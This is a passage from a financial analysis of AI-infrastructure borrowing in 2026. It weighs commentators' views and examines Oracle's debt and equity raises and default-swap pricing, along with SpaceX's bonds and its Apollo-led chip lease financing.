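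The other calculation uses PIMCO's estimates, which put capital expenditure at 94% of operating cash flow in both 2026 and 2027. Spending rises by 26% between those years, so cash flow must also rise by 26%, from about $734 billion to about $926 billion, to keep the share at 94%. If cash flow did not grow, the companies would be about $136 billion short in 2027 before paying any dividends. Investors can check operating cash flow each quarter, which makes it a better test than a general impression of demand.

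PIMCO's analysis is also gloomier than the part Duprey used. He cited it to show that the cloud companies started out financially strong. PIMCO does say this, noting that four of the five had barely any debt after subtracting cash, and it judged the current boom more disciplined than the telecom boom of the late 1990s. But it went on to describe a worsening trend, with falling free cash flow and leases that made the official debt figures too low. Duprey mentioned PIMCO's doubts about demand but said little about the rest.

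The most important omission is who earns the money. In the analysis that Advisor Perspectives republished, PIMCO points out that AI could raise productivity enormously without enriching the companies that borrowed. The profits might go to chip designers or to businesses that use AI, while competition keeps the price of computing low. Railroad investors often lost money this way even though railroads transformed the economy. Watching demand, as Duprey advises, would not reveal this problem, because demand could boom while a heavily indebted data center owner went bankrupt.

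He did see that companies that sell only AI have less room for error than Amazon or Microsoft. On June 2, in Advisor Perspectives' *Investment Discipline Amid the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026), PIMCO had made a similar distinction between large cloud companies and loss-making tenants that depend on a single AI application. But the two groups are connected, because some of those tenants are the cloud companies' customers.

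### Do safe borrowers make the whole safe?

Sparks argues that if most of the money goes to companies that can repay it, the borrowing in general should not be alarming. ZeroHedge rejects this inference, and its argument here is stronger than its leverage figure.

Its best example is a private loan of about $35 billion arranged by the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money to help the AI developer Anthropic use Google's chips. Broadcom, which makes the chips, guarantees part of the arrangement, and Google owns 14% of Anthropic. If Anthropic's revenue fell short, Broadcom could lose orders and have to pay under its guarantee, Google could lose money on its stake, and the lenders could lose whatever the guarantee did not cover. Each company might look safe to an analyst who examined it alone.

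The article that Langer reprinted also describes a more ordinary version. A cloud company signs a long lease, and the data center's developer uses the lease as security for a loan. The loan appears in the developer's accounts, not the cloud company's, and may end up with an insurer that has sold annuities to retirees. ZeroHedge claims that if one of the linked companies stumbles, it will "instantly" drag down all the others. The contracts do not establish that. Losses could spread through them, but how far would depend on the size of the losses, who had guaranteed them and whether someone else wanted the chips or the building.

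Companies can also get into trouble together without any contract between them. The Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by the world's central banks, made this point in its annual report at the end of June. According to Fortune (2026), the bank was concerned that every major hyperscaler was making the same bet, with the five largest spending more than $1 trillion on AI over 2025 and 2026. It warned that earlier investment booms of this kind had ended in recessions. If AI revenue disappointed, all the cloud companies would want to cut spending in the same year, and their suppliers would lose several large customers at once, though the cloud companies might still pay their bondholders in full.

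So a safe borrower can be part of an unsafe system, and may help cause the damage by protecting itself. Sparks's ranking is useful for choosing between Nvidia's bonds and SpaceX's, but it does not show whether the borrowing as a whole was a warning sign, which was the question in his headline.

PIMCO's investment chief, Dan Ivascyn, took a position between the two writers. *Financial Engineering Is Resembling Pre-Crisis Era, Pimco Warns* (Graffeo and Barbuscia, 2026) reports that on June 11 he compared the growing use of complex credit deals to the years before the 2008 crisis. He did not yet see a risk to the whole financial system, but thought the trend would need watching over the next few years. His view seems about right given what anyone could know in June, when the connections were visible but the losses were still hypothetical.

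### Brewer's five stages

The model Brewer used goes back to Minsky and the economic historian Charles Kindleberger, who built on Minsky's work. In its popular form, it begins with displacement, when something such as a new technology changes what people expect to earn. A boom follows as prices rise and more people invest, often with borrowed money. In the euphoria stage, buyers stop asking whether a price makes sense because they expect to sell to someone else for more. Profit-taking comes next, as the more cautious investors sell. The last stage is panic, when prices fall quickly and people who borrowed have to sell at any price.

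This model is useful for describing past crashes but hard to use before one happens. Displacement and boom are easy to recognize, but successful industries go through them too. To say that a market has reached euphoria, one must already know that its prices are too high, which is what is in dispute. The model also comes from studying booms that ended badly, so investors who want to know the chances of a crash also need to look at booms that slowed down without one.

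Outward signs of euphoria, such as lenders accepting worse borrowers for less interest, were mixed in June. By the end of May, data center builders had sold junk bonds for 12 construction projects, compared with four in all of 2025, which suggests a growing appetite for risk. Yet lenders were charging the large cloud companies, their most popular customers, more, which euphoric lenders would be unlikely to do. ZeroHedge reported that these companies' spreads, which for much of 2025 had been narrower than those of a typical AA borrower, had widened to about those of an A borrower. PIMCO added that investors wanted more compensation for 30-year loans to these companies relative to ten-year loans.

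The stock market then fell in late July. MSCI's *What Has the AI Sell-Off Looked like for Credit?* (2026) traces the sell-off to worries about AI spending and negative free cash flow after Alphabet and Tesla reported results on July 23, and describes a similar reaction to Meta's results on July 29. Someone using the five stages could call this the start of profit-taking or, if prices later recovered, a pause in the euphoria. An investor can't know which is right until later, so the label is little help at the time.

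Brewer's claim would be testable if it included a date and a number, such as AI shares losing half their value by the end of 2027. He does commit to a probability above 50% by writing "most likely", which is more than ZeroHedge offers. But the stages describe asset prices, so he could be right about a bubble in AI shares even if there was no debt bubble.

### Writing for shareholders

The four writers address people who buy shares, which affects what they ask. Shareholders want to know whether borrowing threatens future profits, while lenders also need to know whether the interest is high enough for the risk. Duprey and Sparks do not discuss spreads. ZeroHedge warns that cloud companies' spreads could widen further as more bonds come to market, but it does not compare those spreads with likely losses from default.

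Some of the publishers had money at stake. The Motley Fool owned and recommended shares in Alphabet, Amazon, Nvidia and Oracle when Sparks wrote, although Sparks and his clients owned none of the companies he discussed. He criticized Oracle, so the publisher's holdings do not seem to have determined his view. Duprey disclosed no holdings, and an advertisement for a list of ten AI stocks appeared among the main points of his article. ZeroHedge offers the full bank reports behind its articles to paying subscribers, who may well be looking for bad news. Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs, which supplied most of ZeroHedge's numbers, both earned fees from Nvidia's sale. PIMCO buys bonds, so it gains when borrowers have to offer lenders better terms.

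### What would prove them wrong

Sparks has taken the clearest position. If he is right, trouble should appear first at companies that lose money or burn cash, while profitable ones keep paying their debts without difficulty, so a default by a small AI company would not count against him. He would be wrong if a profitable borrower got into serious trouble, or if losses from a weak borrower's failure did real harm to strong ones. He got some support in July, when MSCI found that credit markets reacted far less than shares did and considered the risk of default by the hyperscalers extremely remote, except for Oracle, because its spreads were already high.

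Another finding in the same analysis is less favorable to his argument. The spreads of nearly every hyperscaler had begun to move closely with its share price, widening when the shares fell, which MSCI calls unusual for borrowers of such quality. Lenders were starting to react to the same news that worried shareholders, even though they still expected to be repaid.

Duprey's prediction is harder to prove wrong because it covers most of what might happen. He wrote that the borrowing may look prudent if demand keeps pace and could hurt even Nvidia if it does not. He would be mistaken if AI demand grew as hoped and the debts still went bad, which is consistent with PIMCO's point about who earns the profits, or if demand disappointed and the borrowers cut their spending and repaid.

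ZeroHedge gives no date by which the bubble it describes should burst, and says the risks are not "an imminent solvency problem", so years of on-time payments would not disprove its argument. But if AI revenue rose enough to cover the leases and purchases, and leverage fell as new data centers began to earn money, there would be no reason to call the debt a bubble. Its claim about contagion could be disproved sooner, if one of the linked companies collapsed and its suppliers and lenders absorbed the loss.

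## Oracle's plan to raise up to $50 billion

Oracle most strongly challenges Sparks's view that borrowing by profitable companies is no cause for alarm. It earned $17 billion in its last fiscal year, yet by December 2026 the market was pricing in more than a one-in-four chance that it would default within five years. The company, based in Austin, Texas, became known for its databases and business software. It now also builds data centers and rents them to AI developers, spending far more than its software brings in.

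### The February plan

On February 1, 2026, Oracle (2026) announced that it would raise $45 billion to $50 billion during the calendar year to build data centers for customers including OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. About half would come from a single bond sale and the rest from two kinds of shares. One was mandatory convertible preferred stock, which pays a fixed dividend and later turns into ordinary shares, so Oracle never has to repay the principal in cash. The other was ordinary shares, of which Oracle would gradually sell up to $20 billion at the market price.

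Bondholders had good reason to like the equity half of the plan. Oracle already had about $95 billion of debt, according to Bloomberg (2026). Borrowing the full $50 billion through bonds would have raised that to about $145 billion, but the plan raised it to about $120 billion and funded the same data centers. Shareholders bore the downside, since each would own a smaller part of the company. Oracle also said it did not expect to sell more bonds in 2026, so holders of its existing debt could hope that new bonds would not push down the price.

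Investors needed the reassurance because Oracle's bonds had been trading like junk, although they were still rated investment grade. Over the same weekend, The Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia might back away from a plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, and Oracle said it was "highly confident" OpenAI could raise money and meet its commitments. Axios' *Oracle to raise $50 billion as AI debt piles up* (2026) notes that analysts praised the mix of debt and equity, though Oracle's shares fell 2.5% that Monday.

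On February 2, Oracle sold $25 billion of bonds, as much as Nvidia would sell in June. The market was calm at first, but by March 27 the price of five-year default swaps on Oracle had reached a record 198 basis points.

### From $50 billion to $70 billion

The plan was more than four months old when Sparks presented it as recent in June, and Oracle had just added to it. On June 10, Oracle (2026) said that it expected to raise about $40 billion in fiscal 2027, which runs from June 2026 to May 2027. That included the $20 billion share program from February, so about $20 billion was new. Oracle repeated that it did not expect to issue more debt in calendar 2026.

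Oracle completed the share program by the end of August. On October 28, it told investors it would raise no more than $20 billion of new money from the markets through fiscal 2030, excluding refinancing. It also forecast $30 billion of free cash flow in fiscal 2029. The shares rose 14%, Dina (2026) reports in *Oracle shares jump as it targets $30B in free cash flow*.

Five days later Oracle used the whole allowance. It sold $10 billion of bonds and $10 billion of shares, pricing the shares at $116, 11.2% below their last close before the announcement, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026).

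Oracle's fundraising for calendar 2026 therefore came to about $70 billion, above its planned maximum of $50 billion. The company kept roughly to its planned even split between debt and equity, but it sold bonds more than once. Its statement that it "does not expect" to sell more bonds was not a binding promise, but it turned out to be wrong, and some investors may have bought Oracle's bonds in February or June because they relied on it.

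Moadel (2026), in *Oracle Rallies 6% as $20 Billion Stock and Bond Sale Clears Funding*, reports that the next day some investors thought the sale had settled the question of funding, while others thought it had added to the pressure on the company. The new cap leaves Oracle little room for error, because it expects capital expenditure to peak this fiscal year and next. It plans to cover part of the cost with advance payments from customers, hardware that customers supply, and vendor financing, which usually means paying suppliers later. Vendor financing is also a form of borrowing, so the cap does not limit everything Oracle may owe.

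### Where the cash goes

The figures below come from Oracle's June results and its September results (Oracle, 2026). Capital expenditure is calculated by subtracting free cash flow from operating cash flow.

| $ billion | Fiscal year to May 31, 2026 | Quarter to August 31, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 67.4 | 19.3 |
| Operating income | 20.6 | 6.7 |
| Cash from operations | 32.0 | 23 |
| Capital expenditure | 55.7 | 28 |
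| Free cash flow | −23.7 | −5 |
| Contracted future revenue, at end of period | 638 | 664 |

In fiscal 2026, Oracle's capital expenditure was 174% of its cash from operations, compared with the 100% that analysts expected for the large cloud companies in 2026. Its dividend of nearly $6 billion a year brings the annual shortfall to more than $29 billion.

The August quarter looks better because cash from operations nearly tripled from a year earlier, which left free cash flow only slightly negative even though Oracle was spending on data centers at twice the previous year's pace. Revenue rose by just 30%. AlphaSense's *Oracle Corp Earnings*, a summary of Oracle's call with analysts, attributes the record cash flow partly to customers paying in advance. If cash from operations had grown only as fast as revenue, it would have been about $10.5 billion, and free cash flow would have been about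 minus $17.5 billion.

Customer prepayments reduce the amount Oracle has to borrow, but Oracle collects them only once and must then provide the service for years. Unless new customers also pay in advance, the August quarter is a poor guide to later ones.

In July, Oracle had about $117 billion of bonds in Bloomberg's index of US investment-grade corporate debt, more than any other company outside finance, according to 赵 in *AI风向标！甲骨文债券CDS升至历史新高*. That is 5.7 times its operating income for fiscal 2026. The November sale added $10 billion.

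### A few customers

Oracle can best reassure worried lenders by pointing to its "remaining performance obligations", the value of signed contracts for services it has not yet delivered. These rose from about $138 billion in May 2025 to $664 billion in August 2026, nearly ten times Oracle's revenue for fiscal 2026.

Much of it comes from OpenAI. That contract was originally worth more than $300 billion, according to now財經's *AI丨甲骨文信用風險指標升至新高 股價瀉逾9%*. This would be about 45% of the total if the full amount still counts.

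This is hard to check in Oracle's filings. In the newsletter analysis *Oracle, Adding It Up*, capefearadvisors points out that accounting rules let a company group its customers together, and that Oracle's annual report lists about $500 billion of new contracts under "certain significant cloud contracts". In June 2025 Oracle disclosed that one agreement should bring in more than $30 billion a year from fiscal 2028, again without naming the customer. If OpenAI is the customer, it would owe Oracle about 60% of its revenue at the November 2026 pace.

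Most of this dependence is still to come. No customer accounted for 10% or more of Oracle's revenue in fiscal 2026, according to medici-list.vercel.app's *ORACLE CORP*, a summary of the annual report. About 12% of the contracted revenue was due within a year of May 2026, another 34% in the two years after that, and more than half later.

Last year's accounts show Oracle as a software company with thousands of customers, but if its plans succeed, it will depend heavily on a handful of AI developers by the time a bond due in 2037 matures. Oracle aims for $225 billion of revenue in fiscal 2030, which requires growth of about 35% a year for four years.

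### Can Oracle repay?

Oracle's older businesses, software and cloud applications, are a strength. They brought in $40.4 billion in fiscal 2026, or 60% of revenue. Companies run their accounts, payrolls and supply chains on these products, so they cannot easily leave. The $32 billion of cash from operations is after interest payments. If Oracle could stop building and paying dividends, that cash would repay $127 billion of bonds in about four years.

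Oracle has also shifted some of the risk of the new business to its customers. By June they had prepaid for, or agreed to supply, $75 billion of hardware. According to AlphaSense's summary, customers were using 97.9% of Oracle's AI chips in the August quarter, and when contracts ended, Oracle renewed them or resold the capacity for 20% more. This suggests that Oracle could rent the chips to other customers if OpenAI wanted fewer.

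That last argument holds only if the trouble is limited to OpenAI. If OpenAI lost customers to a rival AI developer, the rival would need chips and might rent them from Oracle. But if people spent less on AI than expected, OpenAI's competitors would also be cutting back, and Oracle would be trying to fill an enormous amount of space in a falling market. The 20% premium comes from a time of shortage, so it doesn't show what chips would fetch in that market.

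Oracle also isn't free to stop building, because most of its contracted revenue depends on data centers it hasn't finished. Delays are a risk even if every customer can pay. In September, BNN Bloomberg reported, citing a source, that Oracle had invoked force majeure over late power for one project. A force majeure clause excuses a company from obligations it misses because of events beyond its control.

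Since Oracle has to keep building, its negative free cash flow puts it in Minsky's Ponzi group. Without the building program, it would be a hedge or speculative borrower, depending on how much debt fell due each year. Oracle could still start paying down its debt from income if it reaches its target of $30 billion of free cash flow in fiscal 2029. It is unusual because a sound old business is supporting a much larger bet, and the same bondholders are exposed to both.

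### What lenders charge

In July, S&P cut Oracle's rating to BBB-, one step above junk. 赵 reports that S&P had repeatedly underestimated how much Oracle would need to spend up front on AI. 财联社 reported that Oracle's five-year credit default swaps reached 203 basis points on July 20, the highest since records began in late 2008.

Oracle's borrowing costs had risen by November, when it sold $10 billion of bonds with coupons ranging from 7.000% for three years to 8.650% for twenty. Interest on the bonds will cost it about $777 million a year. On those maturing in 2031, 2033 and 2046, Oracle is paying about three percentage points more than Nvidia agreed to pay in June, though changes in Treasury yields may explain part of the difference.

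On December 4, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal target. ZeroHedge reported a jump of 30 basis points in Oracle's ten-year bonds. Other market data confirm that the bonds fell sharply, but don't confirm that exact figure. Tradeweb prices cited by now財經 put the yield on Oracle's 2036 bonds at a record 8.91%. The default swaps rose by 21 basis points to a record 385, and yields on the 2031 bonds reached 8.47%, according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*, which summarizes a Reuters report.

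A five-year bond with November's coupon of 7.45% would sell for about 96 cents on the dollar at a yield of 8.47%. Buyers who paid full price would have lost about 4% in a month, more than six months' interest.

At 385 basis points, the swaps would cover losses from a default rate of about 6.4% a year, assuming the same recovery of 40 cents on the dollar as for Nvidia. That implies about a 28% chance of default over five years. *ORCL* (Coleman, 2026) gives 29%. The 6.4% yearly rate is fifteen times the worst yearly default rate in the S&P record for investment-grade companies.

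These odds probably overstate the chance of default. Sellers of swaps want to be paid for uncertainty as well as expected losses, and some buyers of Oracle's swaps, like some buyers of Nvidia's, are probably hedging against an AI slump. A company that takes in $32 billion a year after interest does not usually default soon. The new price therefore looks like fair or even generous pay for the risk, unless OpenAI fails altogether. The March price was much less generous, covering a default rate of about 3.3% a year. Oracle's dependence on OpenAI has changed little since then, but lenders now take it more seriously.

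### Who else would lose

Because Oracle makes up so much of the investment-grade index, its troubles affect people who never chose to lend to an AI company. A pension fund that tracks the index holds Oracle's bonds automatically. If the rating agencies cut Oracle to junk, many insurers and funds would have to or want to sell its bonds, and junk-bond buyers would have to absorb more than $100 billion of debt from one company. Oracle would then pay still more to refinance, at a time when it had promised to raise no new money.

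OpenAI's slowdown also hurt other borrowers. Bonds of AI-linked companies generally fell on December 4, according to 星島日報's *信用風險指標 甲骨文創新高* (2026). Investors treated the news as a warning about the whole industry, which supports ZeroHedge's point that these companies could get into trouble together. So far, though, the losses are in market prices, and Oracle has not missed a payment to any lender.

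Shareholders have lost more, with Oracle's stock falling 7% to 9% during the day to its lowest level in more than three years. The developers who borrowed to build data centers for Oracle to rent are also exposed, although their loans do not appear among Oracle's debts.

Some bondholders have sued Oracle, saying it hid how much it depended on OpenAI. In early December a judge in Manhattan refused to dismiss the suit. The ruling does not mean the claim is true, but Ehsan (2026), in *Oracle to Face Bondholders Who Say It Hid Its OpenAI Risk*, writes that the next phase could force Oracle to reveal a figure it has never disclosed. Oracle's next results are due on December 14.

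## SpaceX's bonds and its borrowing to buy Nvidia chips

SpaceX, which Sparks ranked as the most extreme of the AI borrowers, was losing money when it first sold bonds, whereas Oracle had a profitable older business to borrow against. Elon Musk's company launches rockets and sells Starlink satellite internet service, and early in 2026 it merged with xAI, Musk's AI developer. In June it sold $25 billion of bonds, mostly to replace an existing loan. In the autumn it arranged about $44 billion of separate financing for Nvidia chips, on very different terms.

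### The June bonds

SpaceX had plenty of cash in June. It had just sold shares to the public for the first time, at $135 each, and held about $100.8 billion, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX taps the bond market for the first time to fund AI*. The share sale raised about $75 billion according to that article and $86 billion according to GlobalCapital's *Bond market could define AI's winners and losers*. The higher figure probably includes extra shares that the banks had an option to sell.

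SpaceX borrowed anyway because it had a $20 billion bridge loan to repay by September 2027. A bridge loan is short-term borrowing that a company uses until it can arrange longer-term financing. The loan made up most of SpaceX's $29.1 billion of long-term debt at the end of March. Mahoning Matters' *SpaceX preparing AI bond offering* quotes Matt Woodruff, an analyst at the research firm CreditSights, who expected SpaceX to want a track record with bond investors because it would need money for capital expenditure later.

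Moody's rated the debt Baa1, Fitch BBB+ and S&P BBB, all within the lowest band of investment grade. Moody's relied on Starlink's strength and SpaceX's strategic value to the US government. But The Business Times' *‘A lot of leeway’* (2026) described SpaceX as burning cash and needing future growth to make its finances work, which is unusual for a borrower with such ratings.

SpaceX sought at least $20 billion and, like Nvidia, raised $25 billion. It paid spreads of 110 to 175 basis points, compared with 20 to 65 for Nvidia. Its coupons total about $1.46 billion a year, $255 million more than Nvidia pays on the same amount. If bondholders recovered 40 cents on the dollar in a default, as assumed for Nvidia, SpaceX's spreads would cover the losses from a default rate of 1.8% to 2.9% a year.

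### Ninety billion dollars of orders

Investors ordered $90 billion of SpaceX's bonds, slightly more than the $85 billion they had ordered of Nvidia's eight days earlier. Oracle's February sale was also for $25 billion, so the three order books are easy to compare. The Nvidia swap price below is its July 27 high, and the other two prices are from the week before.

| Borrower and month of sale | Orders ($ billion) | Cover ratio | Five-year spread at sale (basis points) | Five-year default swaps in late July (basis points) |
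|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, February | 129 | 5.2 | 115 | 203 |
| SpaceX, June | 90 | 3.6 | 110 | 164 |
| Nvidia, June | 85 | 3.4 | 35 | 82 |

Among the three companies, the weakest borrower attracted the most orders and the strongest attracted the fewest, so order books were a misleading guide to who was likely to repay. Spreads were a better guide because they at least separated Nvidia from the other two.

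As with Nordstrom, the higher yield is part of the explanation. But investors' orders for Oracle's bonds were also a poor guide to whether the yield was high enough. GlobalCapital reports that demand allowed Oracle to sell at spreads 5 to 15 basis points below the level its banks would have calculated as fair from their usual comparisons. Five months later, the price of protection against an Oracle default reached a record.

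### Four weeks later

SpaceX's bonds fell almost at once. The yields in the table are calculated from the July 21 prices.

| Maturity (July) | Amount ($ billion) | Coupon | Price at sale | Price on July 21 | Yield on July 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 7.0 | 5.350% | 99.92 | 97.71 | 5.9% |
| 2033 | 6.0 | 5.650% | 99.84 | 96.60 | 6.3% |
| 2036 | 6.0 | 5.875% | 99.83 | 94.66 | 6.6% |
| 2046 | 2.5 | 6.600% | 99.93 | 91.19 | 7.5% |
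| 2056 | 3.5 | 6.650% | 99.45 | 89.73 | 7.5% |

Investors who had bought at issue and still held the bonds had lost about $1.2 billion on paper, equal to ten months of interest. The 30-year bond had fallen almost 10%.

Treasury bonds were falling too, which accounts for some of the loss. But SpaceX's spreads had widened by as much as 66 basis points, which explains most of the rise in yield on the longest bonds. GlobalCapital makes the same point by comparing SpaceX's bonds with long-dated Amazon bonds sold in early July, which had lost only about two points. The comparison slightly favors Amazon, because its bonds had been trading for half as long.

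Although SpaceX's 7.5% yield resembled a junk borrower's, about five percentage points of it was the yield on long Treasury bonds. The market still priced SpaceX as a safer borrower than Oracle, which was investment grade. The premium on SpaceX's credit default swaps, 164 basis points, would cover losses from a default rate of about 2.7% a year. Lenders had become more cautious but did not expect a default soon.

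The fall seems to have happened because many of the investors behind the $90 billion had wanted the bonds only at a higher yield, or only for a few days. It did not follow bad results, since SpaceX had not yet published any as a public company.

### Losses, growth and two large customers

SpaceX lost nearly $5 billion in 2025 and another $4.28 billion in the first quarter of 2026, when its revenue was $4.69 billion. The main cause was its AI division, the former xAI, which lost $6.4 billion in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion. That loss was larger than the whole company's, so the rockets and Starlink together seem to have made money.

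Results have improved quickly since then. In the second quarter, revenue was $7.81 billion and the net loss shrank to $541 million, according to *SpaceX Wants to Borrow $40 Billion to Buy Nvidia Chips* (Ehsan, 2026). Revenue nearly doubled to $14.58 billion in the third quarter. *SpaceX signs to rent up to $51.3 billion of GPUs* (Second Order by TKN, 2026) attributes $7.56 billion of that to the AI division, which brought in $813 million a year earlier. The division rents out computing power and sells the Grok chatbot and the coding tool Cursor.

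SpaceX's capital expenditure in the second quarter was $18.37 billion, more than twice its revenue, and $15.83 billion of it went to AI. In August, management expected similar spending in each of the next two quarters. At that rate, and without any cash from operations, the cash SpaceX held in June would last about sixteen months.

SpaceX doesn't fit neatly into Minsky's categories. Its free cash flow puts it in the Ponzi group, but in June it could have repaid all its debt, $39.7 billion at the end of the month, with money it had just raised from shareholders. Its lenders were relying on that cash and on SpaceX's ability to sell more shares, and they will probably have to do so for years. Mahoning Matters cites analysts' estimates that SpaceX will spend about $276 billion on capital projects over four years and have no positive free cash flow until 2030, a year before the first of the June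 bonds matures. Timothy Horan, an analyst at the bank Oppenheimer, expects its debt minus cash to exceed $400 billion by 2031.

SpaceX's strongest evidence of future income is two computing contracts. Google has committed to pay about $30 billion through mid-2029, and Anthropic's contract is worth about $45 billion over a similar period. Spread evenly over three years, the contracts would bring in about $6.3 billion a quarter, equal to most of what the AI division earned in the third quarter.

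Shortly before SpaceX began marketing its shares, Musk posted on X that either side could cancel the Anthropic contract with 90 days' notice, which the prospectus had not made clear. If Anthropic pays about $15 billion a year, SpaceX can be sure of only about $3.7 billion of the contract's $45 billion at any given time.

Anthropic has good reason to remain SpaceX's customer while computing power is scarce. If it left because demand for AI had weakened, SpaceX would have the same trouble replacing it that Oracle would have replacing OpenAI.

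### The chip financing, step by step

On October 6 the Financial Times reported that SpaceX wanted to borrow about $40 billion to buy Nvidia chips, in a deal led by Apollo (KSL, *SpaceX seeks $40 billion financing led by Apollo to buy Nvidia chips*). The plan was for about $10 billion of bank loans and $30 billion of investment-grade debt.

SpaceX does not borrow the money directly. A separate entity, Saturn Funding Trust, borrows it and buys the chips, and an Apollo company manages the trust. The December lease sets out how the money moves:

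1. Before the trust buys a batch of chips, SpaceX pays 15% of the price.
2. The trust pays the other 85% with money from its lenders, so Nvidia and the server builder receive the full price when they sell the batch.
3. SpaceX puts the chips in a data center of its choice and pays rent every quarter for about five years. Each payment covers one-nineteenth of the amount financed, plus interest at an average of about 8.28% a year.
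4. The trust uses the rent to repay its lenders.
5. Once SpaceX has paid everything, it can buy the chips for a nominal sum.

The trust owns the chips and owes the lenders, and SpaceX owes the trust rent. The chips and the right to that rent secure the lenders' claim. The trust is legally separate from SpaceX, which is meant to keep the chips out of reach of SpaceX's other creditors if the company goes bankrupt.

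SpaceX's chip lease has a "hell-or-high-water" clause that makes the rent unconditional, according to the rating agency KBRA, which 财联社's *华尔街官宣迄今最大GPU租赁融资，就算是SpaceX也得支付“AI溢价”* (2026) cites. SpaceX must pay even if the chips break down, are still in crates for lack of a power connection, or have no customers. It can end the lease early only by paying the whole remaining balance and compensating the lenders for lost interest.

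The borrowing may still end up on SpaceX's balance sheet, although the same article describes the structure as a way to keep it off. secwatch.observer's *SpaceX commits to ~$40B GPU finance lease with Apollo-managed entity* (2026) calls the deal a finance lease, which US accounting rules treat much like a purchase with borrowed money. An earlier chip lease also seems to have counted as debt, since Octus links it to much of the rise in SpaceX and xAI's combined debt from $14 billion to about $23 billion during 2025. If the new lease counts in the same way, it would roughly double the $39.7 billion of debt SpaceX had in June.

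### Has the deal closed?

The deal moved faster than the first reports suggested. SpaceX signed a binding commitment letter on October 24. Moadel (2026) reports in *SpaceX Falls 3% Despite Fitch Holding Rating After $40B GPU Lease* that the shares fell even though Fitch left its rating unchanged. In late November the trust's bankers sold about $44 billion of debt, including $32 billion of bonds as well as bank loans. Reuters' *Apollo, Goldman lead $44 billion SpaceX GPU debt financing* (2026) names BlackRock, Goldman Sachs Asset Management and clients of the investment firm KKR as the anchor investors, who promised money early.

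SpaceX signed the lease on December 1. It and the lenders are now committed to the financing, but SpaceX doesn't have the chips yet. It expects the chips to arrive and the rent to start in the first half of 2027.

News reports have put the size of the deal at anything from $40 billion to $51.3 billion. The $40 billion was the October estimate. The $51.3 billion, from December, is the most that the trust may spend on equipment. SpaceX pays $7.7 billion of that up front, which leaves $43.6 billion to finance and roughly matches the $44 billion of debt sold in November. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Secures Up to $51.3 Billion GPU Financing Deal* (2026) describes the December amount as exceeding the November debt sale, but the December amount includes SpaceX's payment.

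With all the chips running, SpaceX would owe about $3.2 billion in the first quarter, according to Second Order by TKN. That is 42% of what the AI division earned in the third quarter, before SpaceX pays for electricity, buildings and staff. Interest over the whole lease would total roughly $9 billion.

### Ehsan's warning about old chips

Omor Ibne Ehsan wrote two articles for 24/7 Wall St. about the plan in early October, before SpaceX had disclosed any terms. On October 7 he contrasted the size of the loan with SpaceX's losses and spending. He pointed out that Nvidia would book the chips as revenue when it shipped them, while SpaceX would be paying for years. Like Duprey, he warned that Nvidia's revenue depends partly on whether its customers can service their debts. He expected the bond sale to take several quarters, but it took about six weeks.

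His second article, *SpaceX, Broadcom and Oracle All Want Billions in AI Chip Debt* (2026), makes the more important argument, that the debt could outlast the chips. AI chips lose value within a few years as better ones appear, while SpaceX's bonds had an average of 11.7 years left to run.

The argument is sound, but the 11.7 years is the average maturity of the five June bonds, weighted by their size, not the maturity of the chip financing. SpaceX sold those bonds mainly to replace the bridge loan. The chip lease runs for about five years per batch, and SpaceX repays part of the debt every quarter. Ehsan's concern applies much more to companies that pay for chips with ordinary 20-year or 30-year bonds.

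Ehsan also expected SpaceX to borrow in its own name and bear the risk of idle chips itself. He contrasted this with Oracle's plan to rent chips from a separate company, whose investors would take the loss if the chips sat idle. SpaceX has since used a separate borrower too, but it still bears that risk, as Ehsan expected, because it must pay the rent whether or not it uses the chips.

### When chips lose value faster than the debt

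A five-year loan can also be risky if chips lose value quickly. Suppose SpaceX borrows to buy $100 million of chips. Under the December terms, it pays $15 million up front and repays $85 million in 19 equal quarterly payments. Under the October terms, it would have paid nothing up front and repaid the full $100 million in 20 payments. The table shows the debt and what the chips might sell for, in millions of dollars, at two assumed rates of decline.

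| Years after delivery | Debt left, December terms | Debt left, October terms | Chips that lose 25% a year | Chips that lose 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 67 | 80 | 75 | 60 |
| 2 | 49 | 60 | 56 | 36 |
| 3 | 31 | 40 | 42 | 22 |
| 4 | 13 | 20 | 32 | 13 |

If the chips lose 25% of their value each year, the lenders are safe throughout under the December terms, but would have been $5 million short after a year under the October terms. The difference comes from the 15% payment, which may be why the lenders asked for it.

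If the chips lose 40% of their value each year, they would be worth less than the debt within the first year. The gap is widest after about two years, when SpaceX would still owe $49 million on chips worth $36 million. If it defaulted then, lenders would recover about 73 cents on the dollar by selling the chips. Across the whole $51.3 billion of equipment, they would lose almost $7 billion.

If the borrower had instead used a ten-year bond with no repayments before maturity, it would still owe $85 million after four years, on chips worth between $13 million and $32 million. This mismatch is much worse, and it is the one Ehsan had in mind.

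Resale values could turn out lower than either assumption. SpaceX is most likely to default if demand for AI computing collapses, and then few buyers would want tens of billions of dollars' worth of used chips. Lenders also worried that they might not be able to recover the chips, because SpaceX plans to put data centers in orbit. The deal's announced purpose is to build data centers on the ground, but Morales (2026), in *Lenders back SpaceX's $43 billion Nvidia GPU deal*, reports that the lease may not include a written promise to keep the chips on Earth.

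### Can rental income repay the loan first?

The usual reply to Ehsan is that lenders need somebody to rent the chips for five years. If the rent repays the whole loan, it doesn't matter to the lender whether the chips are worth anything afterward.

This reply is strongest when a creditworthy customer has already agreed to use the chips for the life of the loan. *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares SpaceX's lease with an $8.5 billion loan to CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips. CoreWeave's lenders rely on a contract with Meta and, with some exceptions, have no claim on CoreWeave itself. They charge about 7%, less than SpaceX's lenders, because Meta is more creditworthy.

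SpaceX's lenders have its unconditional promise of rent, so in a narrow sense the reply applies to them too. But SpaceX has to find the money for that rent, and its customers have promised much less than it has. The Google and Anthropic contracts run to about mid-2029, if Anthropic stays that long. At that point, SpaceX would still owe about $23 billion on chips delivered in spring 2027, more than half of the amount financed. SpaceX already serves those customers with existing chips, so at least part of their payments must cover other costs.

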